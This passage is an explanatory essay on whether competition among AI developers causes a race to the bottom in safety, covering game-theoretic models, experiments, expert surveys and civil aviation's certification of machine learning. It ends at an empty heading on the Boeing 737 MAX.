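# How Competition Among AI Developers Affects Safety in Different Industries and for Different Kinds of Actor

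## The race-to-the-bottom model and what it assumes

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) compete for customers, investors, staff and computing power. Safety work, such as testing a system for dangerous behaviour before release or adding safeguards against misuse, takes time and money, so a careful developer can fall behind a careless one. Many researchers therefore fear a race to the bottom, in which competitors each lower their safety effort in response to the others and all end up less safe than they would have jointly chosen to be. Competition can also produce a race to the top, in which competitors raise their safety effort because buyers, regulators or rivals reward it.

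Both phrases have a history in American legal debates about competition between states. States earn fees and taxes from the companies that register or operate there. In 1974 the law professor William Cary accused them of weakening corporate law to win that business, in a "race for the bottom, with Delaware in the lead". Other scholars accused states of weakening pollution limits for the same reason. *The Race to the Middle* (Magnuson, 2020) contrasts these critics with Ralph Winter and Richard Revesz, who argued that competition between states leads towards efficient rules, and David Vogel, who argued that it can push standards up.

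### Teams racing to build the first AI

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, applied the idea to AI with a short mathematical model in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions lower it, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 0 teams don't care which of them succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

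If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, all teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety level slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. The cut also raises the risk of disaster in the 1/n of races that the team would have won anyway. These two effects balance at s = μ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), which falls to zero only when μ is at least e × n.

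With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams cause a disaster 50% of the time and five teams 80% of the time. Halving the enmity eliminates the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60% for five. A higher μ also reduces the risk, because skill then counts for more in the race and teams gain less by skimping on precautions.

More knowledge makes disaster more likely, a result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues. For two teams with μ = 1 and full enmity, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds if each team learns its own capability, and it is also two thirds if everyone's capability is public. The reason is easiest to see in the public case. Let Δ be the leader's lead in capability over the runner-up, s the leader's safety level and e the level of enmity. The runner-up can overtake only by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it,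 while losing is worth s(1 − e). These amounts are equal at s = Δ/e, and if the leader raises s any further, the runner-up does better by cutting safety to overtake. At full enmity, the chance of disaster is therefore 10% when the leader is 0.9 ahead and 90% when it is 0.1 ahead.

Extra teams usually increase the danger in this model. They can reduce it when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, because then only weak teams take risks, and having more teams makes a weak one less likely to win.

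Armstrong and colleagues did not estimate μ or e from any real industry, so these percentages show only the direction of each factor's effect. Their race has one finishing line and one prize, and no customers, courts or regulators. The model also assumes that a disaster hurts every team equally, as noted in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021). Teams cut corners even though a disaster would hurt them as much as anyone, because a rival's victory is a loss to them too. The model is still a standard reference for the claim that the value of arriving first weakens safety, for instance in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). Newer models, such as the one in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), let firms slow down as the danger grows.

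### Two developers and one market

Most AI companies compete for shares of a market, and two developers are enough to show how the same trap works there. Suppose the market is worth 100. If both developers test their products fully, each gets 50. If only one cuts testing, it releases earlier and gets a share s, while the other gets the remaining 100 − s. Cutting also brings a 10% chance of an accident that costs the cutter L, so the average cost of cutting is L/10. With s = 80 and L = 100, a developer can expect the following:

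| | Rival tests fully | Rival cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests fully | 50 | 20 |
| Developer cuts testing | 70 | 40 |

If the rival tests, cutting brings 80 − 10 = 70 and testing brings 50. If the rival cuts, cutting splits the market evenly again and brings 50 − 10 = 40, while testing brings only 20. Cutting is worth 20 more in both cases, so both developers cut, and each ends up with 40 instead of the 50 it would have had if both had tested. Neither gains customers, and both now risk an accident.

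A developer gains by cutting as long as the extra share, s − 50, is larger than the average accident loss, L/10. This is true while L is below 10 × (s − 50), which is 300 when s = 80. The threshold is the same whatever the rival does, because a developer gains as much share by cutting alone as it wins back by cutting after its rival has.

The result therefore depends on two quantities. The first, s − 50, is a first-mover advantage, the extra market share, data or power that a company gains by releasing before its rivals. The second, L, is what the accident costs the developer that cut testing, and it may be far less than the harm the accident does. An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the firm that causes it, and liability is the part of a harm that the law makes the responsible firm pay for. If the accident does 1,000 worth of damage, mostly to strangers, and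 the developer pays 100 of it, each developer that cuts testing causes an average harm of 100, as much as the whole market is worth, but counts only 10 of that in its decision. If the law charged the full 1,000, both developers would test.

### Why drug companies do not race to the bottom

The example seems to apply to any industry in which companies profit from speed. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, raised this problem with their own argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argued that competitive pressure could lead AI companies to invest too little in safety even when all of them would prefer to invest more. They then asked why such races don't happen in every industry, for instance among drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early.

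Askell and colleagues argue that older industries bear more of the cost of their own safety failures, for four reasons. Regulators forbid companies to skip certain precautions or fine them for doing so. Liability raises L. Market forces can lower s, since buyers who learn that a product is unsafe pay less for it or go elsewhere. If enough buyers do so, s drops below 50, the careful developer gains customers, and the race turns towards the top. The fourth reason is self-regulation, in which an industry polices its own members. Askell and colleagues compare the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants, with Responsible Care, a programme of the American chemical industry. They suggest that the nuclear body may have done better because it is backed by a government agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can impose penalties.

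Drug companies still race, but together these pressures raise the "bottom" to a level of safety that regulators and consumers generally accept.

Askell and colleagues offer this as the most plausible explanation but do not test it. They also concede that seeking a large lead may not be the best strategy in a technology race, in which case the pressure on safety was weaker from the start. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) makes the same point about drug companies in its discussion of competition, but adds that regulation and liability have so far failed to make polluters pay for climate change. Whether the floor is high enough depends on the facts of each industry, which a payoff table cannot establish.

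Askell and colleagues thought that the floor was low for AI. Buyers could not judge how safe a complex model was, and often its developer could not either. Much of the harm would fall on third parties, few rules dealt with AI specifically, and companies could escape national rules by moving. Seven years later, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reaches similar conclusions on several of these points. Victims find it hard to trace a harm to a particular design choice, responsibility is spread over model developers, application builders, deployers and users, and a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious rivals. Several governments have begun to require safety disclosures and incident reports, but too recently for anyone to know how well they work.

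Rivals might also escape the trap without outside help if they compete repeatedly and trust each other to keep testing. Trust alone is not enough in the two-developer example, because a developer that is certain its rival will keep testing still earns 20 more by cutting. Suppose instead that the two developers compete every year, and each responds to a single year of cutting by cutting in all later years. The first to cut gains 20 once and then loses 10 a year, so two years of retaliation cancel the gain and every further year is a loss. This requires that developers can see each other's safety work and expect the rivalry to last. Askell and colleagues consider the problem easier to solve in repeated contests for this reason, but they warn that very rapid AI progress could make the contest more like a single round.

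### Five conditions

These arguments suggest five conditions that affect how much pressure competition puts on safety: who bears the harm, how much being first is worth, whether safety is visible, whether a regulator must approve a product before sale, and whether the developer is ahead or behind. They are the basis for comparing the nine cases that follow, from civil aviation to the rivalry between the United States and China.

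Harm can fall on the developer, its customers or strangers. Customers can take their money elsewhere, but strangers have to rely on courts and governments. Askell and colleagues mention a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen cars over a possible brake fault, which put pedestrians and other drivers at risk as well as the buyers. Liability can make the company pay for such harm, but only up to what it owns. In the example above, a developer with assets of 250 cannot lose the 300 needed to deter it. Partly for this reason, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes requiring the leading AI companies to insure themselves against catastrophes, since insurers would insist on minimum precautions. The article also states that competition among these companies is already driving a race to the bottom.

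Being first is most valuable where customers find it costly to switch, or where an early company can tie up scarce data, hardware or researchers. It is less valuable where followers can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and wait for the rules to settle. Askell and colleagues cite researchers who argue that late movers often do better, and they present their own analysis as a study of the more pessimistic scenarios. The size of the advantage strongly affects whether developers test. If early release won a developer 55 of the market instead of 80, any accident cost above 50 would be enough to keep both developers testing.

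Safety is visible when buyers, regulators or rivals can tell a well-tested product from a badly tested one before it hurts someone. Otherwise, buyers cannot reward careful developers, and rivals cannot hold each other to safety promises. Visible safety differs from visible capability. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams took greater risks when they knew each other's capabilities, but no team could win customers by showing that it was careful.

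Under approval before sale, no one may sell or use a product until a regulator has accepted evidence that it is safe. Liability applies after the harm, so approval matters most where an accident would cause more damage than any company could pay for. Approval also requires more of the regulator, who has to measure safety in advance. Askell and colleagues warn that regulators who cannot do this may be too strict or too lenient.

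A developer's position in the race changes how much it can gain by cutting safety. Armstrong and colleagues found that a leader can take more precautions the further ahead it is. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) report a laboratory race in which they found signs, in an analysis they had not planned in advance, that players who fell behind chose the unsafe option more often. The two-developer example doesn't show this effect because it starts from equal shares. A developer that holds 70 of the market's 100 can gain at most 30 by cutting safety, so an accident cost above 300 will always deter it. One that holds 10 could gain as much as 90, so deterring it might take a cost above 900.

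## When models and experiments predict a race to the bottom

In the two-developer example, both developers knew the chance of an accident in advance. Real developers often don't know whether a new system is dangerous until people use it, though they can learn something by testing it privately and by watching a rival that releases first. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models this uncertainty. In its model, competition causes a race to the bottom under some conditions, but under others it makes firms wait longer to release than is in their own interest.

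### Releasing now or waiting

Two identical firms each have a new AI technology, which is unsafe with probability λ. A firm that has the market to itself earns 1 per period from a safe technology, and all other amounts are measured in units of this profit. If a firm releases an unsafe technology, a catastrophe follows in the same period and the firm pays L.

Each firm can release the technology in the first of two periods or wait for the second. Release immediately reveals whether the technology is safe, and the firm withdraws it if it is not. A firm that waits runs a private test. The test never flags a safe technology as unsafe, but it detects an unsafe one only with probability β.

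The correlation between the firms' risks, ρ, ranges from 0 (independent) to 1 (both technologies are safe or both are unsafe). Choi and colleagues include this correlation because most AI products build on a few similar models. Firms that release in the same period split the market evenly, but a firm that releases a safe technology first has a first-mover advantage and keeps a share k, larger than one half, when its rival arrives.

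A firm that releases in the first period makes an average profit of (1 − λ) − λL in that period. If this profit is positive, both firms release in the first period, as they would if they decided together. Choi and colleagues therefore focus on cases in which the profit is negative.

In the simplest of these cases, the test is perfect, so the firms lose no information by waiting and together do best if both wait. In the example below, λ is 55%, L is 1, the risks are fully correlated, a first mover keeps 80% of the market and both periods count equally. The table gives each firm's average profit over the two periods, as a percentage of what a safe technology earns in one period without a rival.

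| | Rival waits | Rival releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | 22.5 | 9 |
| Firm releases at once | 26 | 17.5 |

Each firm earns more by releasing at once, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release untested technology and earn 17.5 each, instead of the 22.5 each they would have earned if both had waited.

Both firms rush when the gain from going first exceeds the average loss from releasing untested technology. Going first gives a firm an extra k − ½ of the later market, but only if both technologies turn out to be safe, since otherwise there is no rival to take customers from. In the example, the gain is 45% × 0.3 = 0.135 and the loss is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10, so both firms rush.

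If the gain is smaller than the loss but larger than half of it, a firm waits if it expects its rival to wait and releases if it expects its rival to release. Both can release because they would then split the market and each bear half the loss, while the gain stays the same. Choi and colleagues call this outcome a race driven by fear of missing out. In the example, if the risks were independent, the chance that both technologies are safe would fall from 45% to about 20%. The gain from going first would then be about 0.06, which is between half the loss (0.05) and the full loss (0.10). Neither firm would profit from breaking an agreement to wait in this case, whereas either would in the table's case.

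### When firms wait too long

In practice, tests miss things that a release would reveal. If the firms' technologies are similar, each firm also learns from its rival's release whether its own technology is safe, so each would like the other to go first.

Suppose the risks are fully correlated, λ is 59%, the test catches 80% of unsafe technologies and a first mover keeps only 60% of the market. If both firms release at once, each earns 11.5. If both wait and rely on their tests, each earns 9.9. If only one releases, it earns 6.6. Its rival follows only if the technology proves safe, and earns 16.4. So neither firm goes first, and both earn less than if they had released together. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry.

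They then allow for imperfect tests and partial correlation together, with L equal to 1 and both periods counting equally. When a first mover keeps 80% of the market, a race to the bottom can occur if the risk λ is between 50% and about 62%, and too little entry can occur between about 62% and about 73%. Above that, neither firm releases in the first period, which is also what they would choose if they decided together. The boundary between the first two ranges is at λ = 2k/(1 + 2k), where k is the share a first mover keeps, so it falls to about 55% when that share is 60%.

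In the first two ranges, the problem occurs only for some combinations of test quality and correlation. Choi and colleagues also assume that when two outcomes are stable, firms settle on the more profitable one. Without this assumption, fear of missing out can cause a race in the second range too.

A larger first-mover advantage makes a race more likely. So do more similar technologies, because both firms are then more likely to be safe and to compete for the same customers later. Races tend to occur when tests are neither poor nor very good. If tests are poor, the firms would release early even if they decided together, because they learn more that way. If tests are very good, waiting is usually attractive enough that neither firm rushes. But when the first-mover advantage is large and the risk is near the bottom of the range, better tests make a race more likely, because firms keep rushing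 when they would do better to wait.

Risks above 50%, which may look far-fetched, result from setting the firm's liability equal to one period's profit. The average profit from an early release turns negative at λ = 1/(1 + L), which is only 1% if a catastrophe would cost the firm 99 times one period's profit. Choi and colleagues did not work out the three ranges for other levels of liability.

"Too little entry" is also judged from the firms' point of view. If a catastrophe would do very large harm to society, and later periods don't count for much more than the present, society is better off when neither firm releases in the first period, even though the delay costs the firms money. The model also assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe technology before it does further damage. Otherwise, the firm could not act on what it learned from an early release.

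### Liability and its limits

In the model, society loses D in a catastrophe, and the firm pays L of that. If the technology is safe, the firm earns a profit of 1 and consumers gain a further C. Society therefore weighs 1 + C against D, while the firm weighs 1 against L. These comparisons lead to the same decision if L = D/(1 + C). Making the firm pay for all the harm would be too strict, because it receives only part of the benefit and would hold back some worthwhile products.

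If D is 5 and C is 4, the rule sets L at 1, the value used in the table above. Both firms still rush to release, although both they and society would be better off if they waited. Liability makes the firms' joint interest match society's, but each firm ignores the profit it takes from its rival by releasing first.

A higher charge would work in this example, because once L exceeds about 1.3, waiting is better whatever the rival does. With a perfect test, the extra charge has no drawback, since only safe technologies reach the market in the second period. If the test were imperfect, the charge would also discourage some useful later releases.

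Choi and colleagues instead recommend reducing first-mover advantages and making AI systems less alike. They suggest public support for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and more computing power for academic researchers. The two aims can conflict, because an open model that many firms adapt weakens the leader but makes the firms' risks more similar. Where these measures are not enough, Choi and colleagues favour direct, risk-based regulation, such as the European Union's AI Act.

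Their firms decide only when to release, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that real firms also decide how much to spend on safety.

### More firms and shared disasters

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models several firms competing to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. In the model, if more firms share the same total resources, each spends a larger share of its own on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

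Above a critical number of firms, building AGI has a negative expected value even for the winner, but the firms race anyway. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner if all goes well, every firm would lose 300 in a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is 30% whoever wins. Winning is then worth 70 − 90 = −20 on average, so a firm with no rivals would not build AGI. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, a firm that stays out can expect −90, so it does better by racing.

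*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the same trap a "suicide region", in which firms deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by doing so. In its model, worse catastrophes enlarge this region. A catastrophe hurts a firm just as much if it stays out, so the prospect of one gives it no reason to stop.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, greater danger instead discourages racing. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Danger begins when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, and it does not fall as the gap widens. If the danger is low, the firms always race. If it is moderate, they may either race or slow down together. If it is high, only slowing down is stable.

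The models differ on what a firm achieves by holding back. In the first two, a rival goes ahead anyway, so a firm that stops gives up the prize and remains just as exposed. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each firm sees the other's progress and can change its own speed at any time, so a firm that slows down can expect its rival to do the same. Slowing down together becomes harder to sustain if a firm can hide new capabilities for a while before releasing them, because it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

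In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, promises matter for a similar reason. If one firm can convincingly commit to more safety and less speed, its rivals also slow down, and all of them can be better off. According to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, this may explain why some AI executives call for regulation while spending billions on the race. A rule that binds every firm relieves each one of the pressure to keep up.

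Limits on resources, such as a cap on computing power, can make AGI more dangerous. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also raises the risk of catastrophe when AGI arrives if there are more firms than the critical number, but lowers that risk if there are fewer, because firms use some of the resources for safety. A cap in a market with only a few firms would therefore delay AGI but increase the danger. Dziuda suggests having fewer competitors and giving each more support. A cautious government project could also help by encouraging private firms to be more careful. The critical number depends on the model's assumptions, so a government can't tell from these results whether today's market is above or below it.

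### Unequal competitors

In these models, every firm competes with all the others on equal terms, but in real markets some companies have dozens of competitors and others have only one or two. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulates populations of 100 to about 1,000 developers who either always take precautions or never do. Unsafe developers move faster and avoid the cost of precautions, but risk a disaster that would wipe out their gains. Strategies that earn more become more common in the population.

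When every developer competed with every other, the population often ended up unsafe. In a short race in which unsafe developers moved 1.5 times as fast, this happened for disaster risks between 33% and 78%, even though all developers would have been better off taking precautions. Placing developers on a grid, where each competed only with its neighbours, made almost no difference. But when a few developers had many connections and most had few, unsafe behaviour fell for almost all combinations of speed and risk. Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that regulators might influence a whole industry through a small number of companies.

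In very long races, where everyday profits mattered more than the final prize, developers took more precautions than was good for the group when risks were low. A regulator would then have needed to encourage faster innovation.

The simulated developers copied successful strategies instead of planning ahead, and they differed in how many rivals they faced, not in wealth or skill. These results probably apply better to the many companies that build products with AI than to the few that train the most advanced models.

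### A race between two people

Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 338 participants through Prolific, an online service that supplies research volunteers, and matched them in pairs as two companies developing a technology. In each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5. Safe earned 1 point if the rival also played Safe and 0.6 if the rival played Unsafe. Unsafe earned 2.4 points if the rival played Safe and 2 if the rival also played Unsafe.

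The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last, which gives nine rounds on average. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two split the prize if they were level. A winner then risked losing everything earned in the game. The probability of this loss was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The loser faced no such risk and kept the points earned in each round.

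These rules give the following average points for a player in a nine-round race:

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | One Unsafe round, rival always Safe | Always Unsafe, rival always Safe | Both always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 109 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 49 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 12 | 7 |

When the maximum risk is 60% or 90%, two players who always choose Unsafe do much worse than two who always choose Safe, as in a race to the bottom. When it is 10%, the Unsafe pair does slightly better, so that version is hardly a dilemma.

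Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and they expected people who liked gambling, as measured by a separate task, to choose Unsafe more often. But there was no significant difference between the two risk levels (the researchers added the 10% group later), and attitudes to risk did not predict choices. The incentives may explain part of the first result. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe round wins the race, and raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% increases the chance of losing everything because of that round only from about 7% to 10%.

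Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the 2,888 choices players made after the first round. The clearest was that players responded to their rivals. Among players who were level with their rival and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. Players who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

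The evidence about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048) when the analysis accounted for first-round choices and not significant (p = 0.113) otherwise. Among players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, those who were ahead were no longer more cautious.

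Fernández Domingos and Han also compared four simple strategies in a simulation in which more successful strategies spread. Always playing Unsafe did best at a maximum risk of 10%. At 60%, it was best to start with Unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90%, to start with Safe and then copy the rival. This agrees with the finding that players respond to each other. The simulation fitted the real choices best when it allowed for a lot of random behaviour.

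### What a two-person game leaves out

The experiment cannot show that competition made people less careful, because every participant had a rival and the incentive to beat that rival never changed. Testing that would require a comparison group developing the same technology alone. The unsafe choices also endangered only the player who made them, whereas many AI accidents would hurt other people. The online game had no customers, regulators or courts. The players were individuals, 44% of them from South Africa, and companies may decide differently.

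A two-player game also cannot show the effect of additional rivals. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), by Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, extends the game to as many as five players, with AI language models in place of people. In each round, the companies share a fixed benefit of 4 in proportion to their speed, and those that play Safe pay 1. If all play Safe, each company earns 1 per round when there are two companies, breaks even when there are four, and loses 0.2 when there are five. Extra rivals therefore make it harder for companies to play Safe and still make a profit.

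Even so, Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players, and the seven systems they tested behaved very differently. Some could repeat the rules correctly but failed to track the race or calculate their expected winnings, and presenting the same choices differently could change their decisions. Pham and colleagues warn against treating such results as a substitute for human behaviour. The effect of a third or fourth human competitor in this game is still unknown.

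### Evidence from a real market

Vehicle emissions testing offers evidence from real competing businesses. Inspectors must fail cars that pollute too much, but owners want their cars to pass and can go elsewhere next time. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel (2013) studied about 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates and were also more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. Rules restricted the prices facilities could charge, so leniency was another way to attract customers.

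The people who breathe the exhaust have no say in where a car owner goes for a test. Leniency is easy for customers to notice but hard for a regulator to detect. The study measured an association, and places with many testing facilities may differ from other places in ways that affect the results, but it is still one of the more direct demonstrations that competition can weaken safety checks. The inspectors were part of a system of official approval, and private auditors whom AI companies choose and pay could face the same pressure.

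For AI, much of the evidence about who would be harmed is expert opinion. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in three rounds, in which the experts saw one another's anonymous answers and could revise their own. Of the 24 risks they rated, competition that leads companies or states to release unsafe systems shared the highest average severity score, 3.49 out of 5. If companies and governments continued as they were, the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, within five years. With practical, affordable precautions, their estimate fell to 7%. This was among the largest reductions for any risk, though risks with higher starting estimates have more room to fall.

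Across nearly all 24 risks, the experts rated users and other members of the public the most vulnerable, typically at 4 or 5 out of 5. Developers usually got 3 or 4, and companies that supply computing power and data mostly got 2. The most exposed industries were information, finance and national security, while hotels, restaurants and farming were among the least. The experts assigned most of the responsibility for reducing the risks to governments and to developers of general-purpose AI.

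These estimates come from specialists in AI risks, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. The gap between those who face the harm and those who can prevent it is less controversial, and it exists in other industries too. Passengers are the most vulnerable to aircraft failures, for example, while engineers, manufacturers and regulators are responsible for preventing them. Like Askell and colleagues, Saeri and colleagues credit rules and liability with closing this gap in older industries, and they see little of either for AI so far.

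## Civil aviation: rivals who must certify before they fly

Civil aviation has the kind of competition that the race-to-the-bottom model describes. Boeing and Airbus sell most of the world's large airliners, and an airline that has trained its pilots and mechanics on one company's aircraft finds it expensive to switch. But every airliner design must also pass a strict approval process before sale. The two most influential regulators are the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

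### Hunt's study of AI in aviation

Will Hunt, then a graduate researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, interviewed experts from across the aviation industry to find out whether competition was pushing companies to adopt AI carelessly. In *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020), a report for the university's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, he found "limited evidence" of a race to the bottom and some evidence of a "(long, slow) race to the top", according to the centre's announcement, which appears in Longterm Wiki's *Aviation industry shows*. Hunt also argued that claims about races to the bottom often lack empirical support and that competition affects safety differently across industries.

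According to Gupta's (2020) *Research summary*, aviation companies used AI to predict when parts would need maintenance, plan routes and support decisions, but not to fly the aircraft. They invested in testing and verification without outside prompting and were unusually open about their mistakes. Military aircraft makers were even more cautious about automation than commercial ones.

Hunt saw aviation as a useful test because it faces more market pressure than other industries with high safety standards, such as nuclear power. Airlines have thin profit margins and deal directly with the public. They also have reason to want automation, which could perform more consistently than people.

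A serious accident brings fines, lost contracts and lasting damage to a company's reputation, which deters companies from cutting corners on safety. It also hurts competitors, because frightened travellers lose confidence in flying. For this reason the industry discourages companies from publicly competing on safety. When an Airbus advertisement implied that its aircraft were safer than Boeing's, many airlines objected, and Airbus withdrew it.

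The advertisement makes "race to the top" a slightly odd description. If manufacturers can't tell customers that their aircraft are safer, customers can do little to reward them for it, so the pressure to improve safety has to come mainly from regulators and the cost of accidents. Hunt did expect one competitive reward. Companies that pay for safety testing early should be able to use AI in critical functions sooner than their rivals.

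His evidence has two weaknesses. People who work in an industry may overstate how careful it is. Companies were also waiting for regulators to set standards for AI, so the interviews cannot show how they would have behaved if they had been free to use it in flight control.

### Why machine learning is hard to certify

Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that engineers certifying aircraft software must document its requirements, trace its behaviour to them and test that it meets each one. They also have to show that the software stays safe when equipment fails or a sensor sends bad data. The FAA and EASA accept the same software standard, known as DO-178C in the United States and ED-12C in Europe. It requires more evidence as the possible harm increases, from level D, for software whose failure would have minor effects, to level A, for software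 whose failure could destroy the aircraft.

Machine learning doesn't fit this process, because engineers train a system on data instead of writing its rules. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes the problems from the perspective of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights, which nobody can match to individual requirements. It may perform badly in conditions missing from its training data. Engineers usually train it on powerful computers and then convert it for the smaller ones on board, and the conversion can change its behaviour slightly.

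Even code coverage, a basic check on how thorough testing has been, stops working for neural networks. Suppose a conventional program contains an instruction that applies only below 1,000 feet. If every test takes place above that height, a coverage check shows that the instruction has never run, so the engineers know what they have missed. A neural network typically puts every input through the same calculations. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that one test can therefore reach 100% coverage while leaving engineers with almost no idea how the network will respond to other inputs.

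An airline might also want to retrain a system as new data arrive, but the retrained system would no longer be the one the regulator examined.

### What regulators allow

EASA began by writing general guidance, in which it asks developers for "learning assurance", meaning evidence that they have found and corrected errors in the training process and that the system will work on data it has not seen. EASA also sorts AI by how independently it operates. Level 1 systems assist people, level 2 systems act under human oversight, and level 3 systems work with little or no human intervention.

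In its cautious 2024 guidance, EASA said it would not initially accept machine-learning parts at software levels A or B, the two most critical. Developers also had to finish training a system on labelled examples before installing it, so it could not learn in flight. A machine-learning part is not treated more leniently because it is a small piece of a larger system.

In November 2025, EASA proposed its first AI regulations, covering systems that assist people or work with them. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had yet to respond to them in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will adapt the rules to particular areas of aviation. The European Union's AI Act leaves most of this regulation to aviation law, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains, so companies do not face a second, general set of rules for the same aircraft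 part.

In June 2026, EASA also published draft guidance on level 3 systems, including operations with no person present, and on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The guidance does not itself authorise such systems. In a September paper for regulators in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) wrote that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations".

The FAA started with individual projects. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, requires AI to be shown to be safe before it is used in aviation. The agency prefers to begin with low-risk functions and with systems that stop learning once installed.

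An early example is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. It replaces an algorithm that needed much more computing power. Collins deliberately chose a level D function, in which the pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so that Collins and the FAA could concentrate on what evidence to require for a neural network. Collins described the network's design, the conditions in which it would operate, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed on a method for showing that it met existing rules.

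An international committee is writing a joint standard for machine learning, with both regulators taking part. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first version in mid-2026, covering only software levels C and D because the committee had not agreed on how to assure levels A and B. The FAA was concerned that the draft focused on how developers build a system and gave too little attention to how the finished system performs. Without a common process, companies might have to certify the same system twice, which could make some uses too expensive.

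### Where airlines use AI, and what caution costs

Airlines therefore use machine learning mostly on the ground. According to Military Aerospace's *How AI is already changing commercial aviation*, the technology helps them adjust schedules, choose routes and spot signs of wear, such as a slight increase in engine vibration, before a part fails. Drones photograph aircraft and software picks out possible dents or cracks, but certified inspectors still decide whether the aircraft is fit to fly. Developers are also beginning to offer decision aids for the cockpit. One such aid, a finalist in a September 2026 EASA competition, helps crews organise information and compare options, and its maker stresses that the pilot remains in charge.

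This caution delays useful products as well as dangerous ones. PilotEye, developed by the American avionics company Avidyne and the aircraft AI specialist Daedalean, uses cameras and neural networks to warn pilots of small aircraft about drones, gliders and other traffic that may not broadcast its position. Future Transport-News' *Behind the Scenes* reports that Avidyne applied for FAA approval in December 2021, with EASA reviewing the system in parallel. Almost four years later, in October 2025, AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, reported that regulators had still not certified any safety-critical AI for civil aviation. If PilotEye works as intended, the wait has left pilots without a warning that could prevent collisions.

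Long reviews are also hard on companies that are short of cash, since they earn nothing from a product until it is approved. Hunt gave this as one reason automation was spreading slowly. The first applicant also has to help the regulator work out what evidence to ask for, and later applicants benefit from the answer. Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, told AOPA that nobody had tried the new certification concepts in practice before PilotEye. Each company might reasonably prefer a rival to go first, much as in the "too little entry" outcome of Choi and colleagues' model.

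Companies can also turn to customers with different rules. The aerospace company Destinus has bought Daedalean and plans to continue its civilian work while speeding up military uses, including guidance for interceptors and cruise missiles, according to Aerospace Testing International.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

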